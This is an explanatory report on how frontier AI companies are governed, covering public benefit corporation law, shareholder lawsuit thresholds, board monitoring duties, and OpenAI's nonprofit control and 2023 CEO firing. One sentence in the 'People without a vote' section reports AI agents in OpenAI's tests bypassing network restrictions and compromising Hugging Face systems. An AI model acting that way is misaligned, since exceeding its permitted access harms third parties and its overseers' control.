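# Corporate governance of frontier AI companies and the power of big technology firms over them

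## What corporate governance has to do for frontier AI

Corporate governance is the system of powers and duties that determines who makes a company's decisions, for whose benefit, and who can remove those who make them badly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes it in its *Principles of Corporate Governance* as a set of relationships between a company's management, board, shareholders and stakeholders. Frontier AI companies, of which there are only a handful, train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The leading American ones are for-profit corporations, so their boards and managers decide whether to train or release a very capable model, much as they would decide whether to open a factory.

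### Shareholders, directors, officers and the charter

Shareholders put money into a company in return for shares, which normally give them part of the profits and a vote. They do not run the business, although Open Casebook, an online library of law textbooks, notes that people commonly believe they do. Their main power is to elect the board of directors, which is legally in charge of the company and appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and the other senior managers are the company's officers. The charter is the founding document a company files with the state. Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic and many other large American companies, calls it the certificate of incorporation.

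Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs its management, unless the law or the charter provides otherwise. Founders can therefore use the charter to give some of the board's powers to somebody else. The charter must also state the company's purpose, but "any lawful act or activity" is enough, so it need not commit the company to any particular purpose.

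A director is a fiduciary, which the open-textbook publisher Lumen Learning describes as a person who holds power for another's benefit. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Courts defer to the business judgment of directors who meet those duties, so a judge will not normally ask whether they made the right choice.

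Most corporate governance exists to protect investors from managers, who may waste investors' money or pay themselves too much, and whom investors cannot watch. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe how venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, deal with this risk by insisting on board seats, through which they hire and fire senior managers and approve pay and budgets. At listed companies, whose shares anyone can buy on an exchange, the usual tools are board oversight, pay that takes account of risk, and plans for replacing the chief executive. Whitehead lists these tools in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, but warns that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper.

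### People without a vote

The worst harms from a frontier model would fall mostly on people who own no shares in the company that built it. Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing of November 2026 that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Smaller harms to outsiders have already happened. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models.

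A board that serves its shareholders faithfully can still choose badly for everyone else. Suppose that a release would earn $5 billion and carry a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage to people outside the company. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the gain. If courts could make the company pay in full, a loyal board would refuse the release. The release would look profitable if the victims could not trace the harm to the company, if the damage exceeded everything the company owned, or, in the extreme case, if nobody survived to sue.

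In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) expects the owners of a company building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) to care about more than profit, because they live in the same world as everyone else. But these shareholders have little influence without votes. Activist shareholders at Meta spent years trying to raise policy issues, including children's safety, at annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the concerns about children, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

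Governance at a frontier AI company must therefore also give weight to the interests of people who have no vote. One way is to change the directors' duty. In a public benefit corporation, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Another way is to appoint a mission guardian, a person or body that can override investors to protect that purpose. Both weaken investors' control over managers, but a chief executive whom shareholders cannot remove has more freedom to release a dangerous model as well as to hold one back. A guardian may also be unable to use its formal power. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits when they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he returned five days later, after what TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes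 as a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff.

### Four positions in the industry

How much a governance rule can achieve depends on where a company stands in the industry.

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on larger firms for computing. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $600 billion with about eight partners over a decade, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and much of that is payable whether or not the company uses the capacity. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total in the prospectus at roughly $800 billion. Amazon and Google are among both Anthropic's main suppliers and its top shareholders. At such a lab, a contract can settle a decision before the directors meet, even if the board is well designed.

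Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon run AI labs inside much larger businesses. Their labs do not depend on repeated funding rounds, but a safety objection has to go up through a company whose board also oversees advertising, shops or office software. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon are also cloud providers, which rent out computing in their data centres. Google competes with Anthropic, sells it computing and owns part of it.

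Elon Musk controls SpaceX, the rocket company he founded. He merged his AI company, xAI, into it, and SpaceX listed in June 2026. He and other insiders hold supervoting shares, which Whitehead reports carry ten times the votes of an ordinary share. These shares secure Musk a clear majority of the votes, so nearly every question about the board is also a question about him.

Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, has power over other AI companies because they must buy its chips. Anthropic's prospectus included plans for a private sale of shares to companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) noted that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, the fall in the company's shares pulled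 down the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

### The case for and against corporate guardians

The simplest argument for leaving advanced AI to large companies is that they can pay for it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and that another jump of the same size was possible by 2030. That would require a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Universities and start-ups cannot raise such sums, whereas Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in a single month. A few large companies also own most of the chips and employ most of the skilled people.

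Concentration is also useful to regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because so few firms build these systems, regulators can see what they do without greatly expanding the state. Rich companies also have money to lose, and Meta could agree to pay $18 billion because it had the money. The security argument for concentration is weaker. A large firm can afford better defences than a small one, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. That level is likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

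Bostrom offers the fullest defence of having one or more companies build AGI under government rules. The companies would have strengthened boards, and their shares would be open to buyers worldwide, including rivals of the United States. He argues on practical grounds that property law and company law are old and tested, that foreign investors would have less reason to race against or sabotage a project they partly own, and that the arrangement needs no new treaty because the present situation already resembles it.

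Bostrom also argues that shareholding is fairer than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone holds the same, to 1, where one person holds everything. His rough estimate for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States took over AGI and gave each American an equal stake, 4.2% of humanity would hold everything, and the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Ownership through shares is therefore slightly less unequal. But the estimate for shares measures money, and Bostrom applies it to influence as well. At today's companies, influence is not always proportional to financial stake. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's seven co-founders direct 50.1% of the votes on many matters, however many shares the public buys. Bostrom wants votes spread widely, but his own sketch allows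 a class of founders' shares with 1,000 votes each.

The first argument against is that nobody elected these companies to make decisions that, in Belfield's words, "could affect humanity as a whole". He also sees little guarantee that they would share the benefits. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* describes the largest AI firms as facing a crisis of legitimacy.

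Frontier AI companies' interests also conflict with this task, because competition, shareholders and finite cash push them to release quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the leaders of the largest labs said in September 2026 that progress is too fast and that none of them can slow down alone. This counts against relying on any one company's good intentions. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that talk of a race with China lets large firms present demands for accountability as a threat to the nation. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) instead uses the security argument to call for publicly owned computing and models, and for regulating private AI firms like public utilities.

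Disclosure is poor, and a stock market listing only partly improves it. Anthropic's prospectus runs to 318 pages, nearly 100 of them on risks, but the law requires a prospectus in order to inform potential investors. Zvi, who read it closely, found only brief mention of existential risk and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger. Investors can now learn what Anthropic owes for computing, but securities law is much less help to outsiders who want to know which named person could halt its next model.

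### National and allied projects

Two alternatives to private development recur in the literature. One is a project run by a single government, often compared to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The other is a joint project of several allied governments, with companies as partners. Belfield ranks all three options on each of seven criteria, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Criterion, and what Belfield means by it | Companies | One nation | US-led allies |
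|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair, and it shares benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: it can keep models from thieves | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: it deploys nothing before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it avoids races that lead to shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse: its owner is unlikely to turn AI against people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
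| Feasible: it has a fair chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A national project does best on security, because a state can impose strict checks on staff, buildings and networks, and worst on peace, because other states may fear its purpose and respond by racing or making threats. It also concentrates power in one government. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman was not told while he was vice-president. The allied project would answer to several democratic governments, which is why Belfield ranks it first on five of the seven.

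These ranks are one scholar's judgement, offered as a contribution to an open debate. They also don't show how much feasibility matters, since a project that never starts can't protect anyone, however well it would have scored on the other six criteria. Events since 2024 have shifted feasibility further in the companies' favour. Belfield thought that private firms might have to risk everything they had to stay at the frontier, and that the cost might eventually require states; one lab has since signed commitments on the scale he had in mind. *Soft Nationalization* calls a new Manhattan Project unrealistic, given the private money already in the industry, and expects Washington to extend its control gradually instead. Joint projects still attract interest, though. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership on the grounds that the United States controls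 about 75% of the world's AI computing, a lead that no middle-sized economy can close alone.

Company boards would still have work to do under an allied project, since Belfield's version is a partnership that could include Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bostrom points out that regulators need time to write rules, so the faster AI advances, the more depends on the values and competence of the people in key positions, including those on company boards.

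### Questions to ask of any frontier AI company

No single mechanism settles whether a company is fit to hold this power. Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum examined nine types of actors, inside and outside the corporation, who can improve its governance. They found that the best results often come when several act together, according to the summary of their paper in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). Seven questions cover most of what a company's governance has to address. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a strict standard for answers to such questions. Answers should give a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested one, the answer should say so.

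1. What duty binds the directors? Look for whom they must serve by law, and for who could sue them if they did not.
2. Who appoints the directors, and who can remove them? The answer may be shareholders, founders, a nonprofit or a trust, and different seats may have different masters.
3. Who supplies the company with chips, computing and money, and what could those suppliers withhold?
4. Who can stop a model? Stop authority is the power to halt training or release, which is more than the right to advise a halt.
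5. Who can object from inside, and what happens to their job and their shares if they do?
6. Who checks from outside, what may they see, and what can they do if the company disagrees with them?
7. What happens when safety costs money? Past conduct is the best evidence here, above all any occasion when the company gave up revenue or time that a rival would have taken.

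## Writing a public purpose into the directors' legal duties

The founders' choice of state and type of corporation determines most of the directors' legal duties and to whom they owe them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law, as is OpenAI's for-profit company. Alphabet is an ordinary Delaware corporation, SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, and xAI was first incorporated in Nevada.

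| Form | Directors must | Directors may | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware corporation | Act with loyalty and care for the company and its shareholders | Spend on safety if they can connect it to the company's long-term value | Any shareholder, even with one share |
| Delaware PBC | Balance shareholders' money, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit | Put safety ahead of profit in an informed and disinterested decision | Over the balance, holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million in stock if the company is listed; over other breaches, any shareholder |
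| Ordinary Texas corporation | Act with loyalty and care for the company | Promote a social purpose, even one the charter does not mention | Any shareholder, unless a listed company sets a minimum holding of up to 3% |
| Ordinary Nevada corporation | Act in good faith and on an informed basis in the company's interests | Weigh the effects on employees, customers and society | Any shareholder, but directors are liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law |

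### What an ordinary corporation allows

Delaware law gives an ordinary board wide discretion. Directors who delay a model can explain that a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and a court will normally defer to that judgment. Their legal position is weaker if they admit to giving up shareholders' money for someone else's sake. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders who controlled Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had adopted a takeover defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the site's community culture. Delaware's Court of Chancery struck the defence down, reasoning that directors of a for-profit company may not openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders.

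*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) bears more directly on harm to outsiders. A Meta shareholder argued that the directors should consider the damage Meta did to its investors' other holdings. The court disagreed, holding that directors owe their duty to shareholders as owners of that one company. Shareholders may well care about the world they live in, as Bostrom expects, but an ordinary Delaware board does not have to act on that concern.

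Directors have the least freedom in a takeover bid. Since the *Revlon* decision of 1986, a Delaware board that sells control for cash has had to seek the best price reasonably available. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis says Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed considerations other than price.

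Texas and Nevada give directors more protection than Delaware does. A Nevada board may consider the interests of society at large without adopting a special corporate form, and its directors rarely face personal liability. These rules protect directors who release a dangerous model after a careless review as much as those who hold back a profitable one.

### The Delaware PBC statute

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, sections 361 to 368, governs PBCs. A PBC is a for-profit corporation, and ordinary corporate law applies to it except where these sections differ.

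Section 362 requires the charter to name one or more specific public benefits. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders as such. The statute's examples include artistic, religious and technological effects. The definition is wide enough to cover both preventing an AI disaster and supporting opera.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, reports that OpenAI's PBC must advance OpenAI's mission "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's clause describes how the company should behave, whereas OpenAI's describes a result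 for the world. Neither contains a test that a judge could apply to a particular release. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced the phrase.

Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the three interests, and it covers outsiders only if the company's conduct materially affects them. Because the statute uses the word "shall", directors may not ignore any of the three. But it assigns them no weights or order of priority.

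Section 365(b) then protects the directors' choice. A director satisfies the duty to shareholders and the company if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In the previous section's example, releasing the model carried a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage to outsiders. A board that read the test results, debated them and held the model back would probably meet the standard, and so would a board that read the same results, doubted the 1% estimate and released the model.

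Under section 365(c), a director's share ownership does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. If a director has no such conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the two other sections that govern whether a company can excuse its directors from paying damages and cover their legal costs. A company can reverse this second rule in its charter, which would expose its directors to more personal risk.

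The people the balancing duty is meant to help cannot enforce it. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. If Anthropic released a model that helped someone attack a hospital, the patients might sue the company for negligence, but they could not sue the directors for balancing badly. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its nonprofit parent also answers to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

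Section 366 requires a report to shareholders at least every two years. It must give the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of those affected, the standards by which the board measures progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board chooses the objectives and standards and assesses its own success. Experts told Ortutay that this kind of freedom gives Anthropic wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. A company's charter or bylaws can also require annual reports, publication, a third-party standard, or outside certification. These options cost little, and at a frontier AI company they would give outsiders something to check.

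### How much stock a lawsuit takes

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Open Casebook notes that section 327, Delaware's general rule on such suits, sets no minimum holding, so one share is enough at an ordinary corporation. Section 367, however, requires plaintiffs suing to enforce a PBC's balancing duty to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need the lesser of 2% or shares worth at least $2 million on the day they sue.

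Anthropic listed at what Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, report as a fully diluted valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, which counts shares the company has promised but not yet issued. The difference that listing makes is easy to work out:

- If Anthropic were unlisted at that valuation, the plaintiffs would need 2% of $1.5 trillion, or about $30 billion in stock.
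- Because it is listed, they need the lesser of $30 billion and $2 million, which is $2 million. At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) announced for the offering, that comes to about 24,100 shares.

The listing therefore cut the required holding by a factor of about 15,000. The dollar threshold is lower than the 2% threshold for any listed company worth more than $100 million. Before the listing, only the very largest investors, or a group with a comparable combined stake, could have sued. Now a pension fund can easily qualify, and so could ten employees with $200,000 in shares each. OpenAI is still unlisted, so only the 2% rule applies to it.

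Making it easier to sue does not necessarily promote safety, because a hedge fund with $2 million in Anthropic shares can also complain that the directors gave the public benefit too much weight and the shareholders too little. Section 365(b) would protect the directors against this complaint as well as the opposite one, and the plaintiff would have trouble winning damages in either case. A plaintiff could more realistically seek a court order against a particular act.

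In 2019, the threshold in section 367 applied only to derivative suits, so small shareholders could argue that they were still free to sue in their own names (Delaware Code, *Derivative suits*, 2019). By 2020, it applied to every type of claim, including individual and derivative ones (Practical Law, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, 2020).

SpaceX's bylaws require shareholders to hold 3% of its shares to bring any suit on the company's behalf, a limit that Texas has allowed listed companies to adopt since 2025. The Los Angeles Times estimated SpaceX's value at listing at about $1.75 trillion, which would make a 3% stake worth about $52.5 billion. The rule is also broader than Delaware's because it covers claims that an executive enriched himself at the company's expense, which an Anthropic shareholder could bring with a single share.

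A company's charter and bylaws may further limit shareholder lawsuits, so they are worth reading when judging the company. A Delaware company can require shareholders to bring internal disputes only in Delaware's courts, and can excuse directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. It cannot make a losing shareholder pay the company's legal fees in such a dispute. For a Texas company, the first terms to check for are a minimum shareholding requirement and a waiver of jury trial.

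### The duty to monitor critical risks

Directors can also be liable for failing to monitor the company. The rule comes from *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly made illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's Supreme Court gave the rule its present form in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, and for years almost all of them lost.

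*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims more credible. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. In 2021, the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over two crashes that killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5 million.

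The *Caremark* rule might cover a failure of AI safety, because a frontier AI company whose board had no way of hearing about dangerous capabilities would look a lot like Blue Bell, particularly if its prospectus had warned of catastrophe. A *Caremark* claim is not a suit to enforce the balancing duty, so on the wording of section 367 a PBC shareholder with a single share could bring one.

There are serious obstacles, though. A board that holds regular safety briefings will usually pass the test, even if it then makes a reckless decision, because the rule punishes only bad faith. Any damages repay the company for its own losses, so harm to other people counts only to the extent that the company had to pay for it. The courts have also mostly applied the duty to breaches of law. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company through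 which hackers had reached its customers, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke any cybersecurity law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, weakens that last obstacle by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Directors who knew that their company was breaking its framework and did nothing would be ignoring a breach of law as well as a danger, and courts would not have to extend *Caremark* very far to cover that.

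Fan and Nguyen would make the monitoring system compulsory by amending corporate law to require an AI safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Directors could then no longer claim that nobody had told them about safety risks, but the committee would not give them a reason to act on what they heard.

### How xAI dropped its benefit status

A company can also abandon its public purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit company. In April 2023 it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's near-equivalent of a PBC, with the purpose of creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment". It ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. xAI still described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI, starting in November 2024 and again in May 2025. CNBC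 and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, reported the change in August 2025.

The legal form had lasted thirteen months. Nevada requires benefit corporations to publish annual benefit reports, so a missing report was one of the few signs an outsider could have noticed.

Delaware has also made it easier to stop being a PBC. Section 363 once required a two-thirds vote for certain changes, but the current version does not. Materials from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021) include an appendix on when the old requirement applied. A PBC can now drop its purpose as it would amend any other part of its charter, normally with the board's approval and a majority of the votes, unless the charter requires more. Founders who want the purpose to last should require a larger majority or the consent of a mission guardian. According to The Standard's *Who controls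 powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic's directors would remain bound by the public benefit provisions even if the special share that elects most of the board passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission.

### Permission without compulsion

Critics object that the PBC form permits a mission without compelling anyone to pursue it. The statute largely supports this objection, because the directors decide how to weigh the competing interests, write the report and owe no duty to the public. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all of them resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. There is little other experience with PBCs. Ortutay names Warby Parker, Lemonade and Veeva Systems, which sell glasses, insurance and software, among the few listed PBCs, all of them far smaller than the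 AI companies.

The reply is that permission matters to directors who already want to choose safety. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this reduces near-term shareholder value. Investors who buy after such a warning will find it hard to claim they were misled.

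How much the PBC form adds depends on the decision. An ordinary board can already postpone a launch by a few months and defend the delay as prudent. The PBC form helps most with choices that directors can't justify by long-term profit, such as refusing the highest bidder or leaving a market for good. For example, in its published Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and to assist it, if that rival comes close to building AGI first. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation would struggle to defend handing the market to a competitor, but PBC directors could cite their duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with the company's public purpose.

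A binding duty to put the mission first has to come from the company's charter. OpenAI agreed with the two attorneys general in 2025 that its PBC's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. This replaces the three-way balance with a single duty for the decisions that matter most to outsiders. But the directors still judge what the mission requires, and courts will rarely overrule them, so much depends on who appoints them.

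## Putting a nonprofit in charge of the board: OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the whole board of the public benefit corporation that builds and sells OpenAI's models. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must use its money for its stated purpose, so its own directors have no duty to investors. This makes a nonprofit well suited to protecting a company's mission. It also makes raising money difficult, and OpenAI has changed its structure twice to make it easier.

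### From donations to shares

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Donors funded it, including Elon Musk, who gave $38 million, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk left the board in 2018, the same year his co-founders rejected his proposal to take control of OpenAI or fold it into Tesla.

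Donations could not pay for the computing OpenAI wanted. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give them to staff, but capped what each stake could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment produced $1.5 billion, for example, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, so it could dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected.

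OpenAI's nonprofit status also made it hard to raise capital and to pay employees in shares, according to Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor interviewed in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). SoftBank, a Japanese investor, made part of its 2025 investment conditional on a restructuring. OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

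In October 2025 the subsidiary became a PBC with ordinary, uncapped shares, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft received about 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), and the Foundation about 26%. Staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still put the Foundation's stake at 26% in November 2026. That month OpenAI was raising about $30 billion at a valuation that could exceed $1.4 trillion. New shares on that scale would reduce a 26% stake to about 25.4%.

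Exchanging the cap for shares left the nonprofit better off if OpenAI did moderately well but worse off if it did extremely well. Suppose the capped claims of all investors and employees came to $1 trillion. If OpenAI were worth $1.2 trillion, the old structure would have given the nonprofit the remaining $200 billion, while its 26% stake would be worth $312 billion. At $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the cap, but its shares would be worth only $1.3 trillion. The nonprofit would get the same amount under either structure if OpenAI were worth about $1.35 trillion. The Foundation is due extra shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold, which would narrow the gap at high valuations.

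Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, accepts that the Foundation can start spending sooner, from a stake it values at close to $200 billion. It still calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, partly because the cap would have limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful.

### The firing of November 2023

Under the capped-profit structure, the nonprofit's board used its greatest power, firing the chief executive, once. In November 2023 the board had six members, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. On 17 November the other four fired Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. The directors named two interim chief executives within three days.

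Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and it learned of the board's decision to fire Altman only minutes before the public did. Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. When the talks failed, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

That offer gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go, and on Monday they published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Nearly all of the 770 employees joined the threat, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, joined even though he had voted to fire Altman. In the letter, employees complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the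 mission". They also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November in California, when it was already Wednesday on the East Coast, so accounts differ on whether he was gone for four days or five. Of the directors who had fired him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

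In March 2024 OpenAI announced the findings of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's firing. It also found that the directors had been entitled to fire him, but that his conduct had not required it. OpenAI published only a summary, and people still disagree about what happened. Gioino writes that the firing was reportedly due in part to safety concerns, and notes that former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them.

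The distinction between trust and safety is also less clear than the review's summary suggests. Part-time directors learn about a model's dangers mostly from the chief executive and his staff, so if they cannot believe what he tells them, they cannot oversee safety, even if no particular model is in dispute.

### A power too costly to use

The directors had a strong legal position, and no court ordered them to take Altman back. But nearly everything that made OpenAI valuable could move elsewhere. The staff could resign, and Microsoft had money, computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, largely the same people would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could overrule the management. So even a director willing to sacrifice OpenAI for its mission had a good reason to take him back.

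Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has compared OpenAI's guardians with those of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". He believes their attempt to make OpenAI safer probably made it less safe. Altman stayed, the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats, and several leading safety researchers later left.

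His conclusion relies heavily on one episode that the directors handled badly. They asked hundreds of people to accept the loss of a popular chief executive, and perhaps a large payout, without telling them why. A board that published evidence and had a permanent successor ready might have kept more of its staff. It is also hard to know what a weaker nonprofit would have achieved, since Altman might have had even more freedom if nobody could fire him.

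The episode shows that a guardian needs less drastic powers than dismissing the chief executive. Delaying a model by a month costs the company some revenue but gives few employees a reason to resign. Guardians who can demand information, order a further test or postpone a release can use these powers regularly, so staff and investors come to expect it. OpenAI's 2025 agreements give the Foundation several such powers.

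### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI was a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated. Jennings attached her conditions to a formal statement that she did not object to the restructuring. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract whose main terms are in the table below.

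| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them | The power lasts while the Foundation keeps its special "Class N" shares, which its own board may give up |
| Major changes | The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or, in most cases, create other shares that vote on directors | Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board |
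| Safety and security decisions | The PBC's directors may consider only the mission | OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count |
| Safety and Security Committee | The committee belongs to the Foundation, has a right of approval over the PBC's safety decisions, and can halt a release | The contract containing the right of approval is not public |
| Overlapping boards | The committee's chair and at least one other Foundation director stay off the PBC's board | The rest may sit on both boards |
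| Notice | California gets 21 days' warning before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside the state | The agreement gives the state no express veto |
| Monitoring | Senior PBC managers are available to meet the state's lawyers quarterly, and a committee of Foundation directors twice a year; the PBC reports publicly every year | OpenAI helps to set the agenda, and the meetings are private |
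| Enforcement | The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing | Nobody but the two parties can rely on it |

The Foundation controls the PBC's board through its Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint directors, so it would keep that right even if new investors reduced its 26% stake to 5%. The agreement calls the power to appoint directors "sole" but not the power to remove them, so other shareholders may also be able to remove directors, though the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

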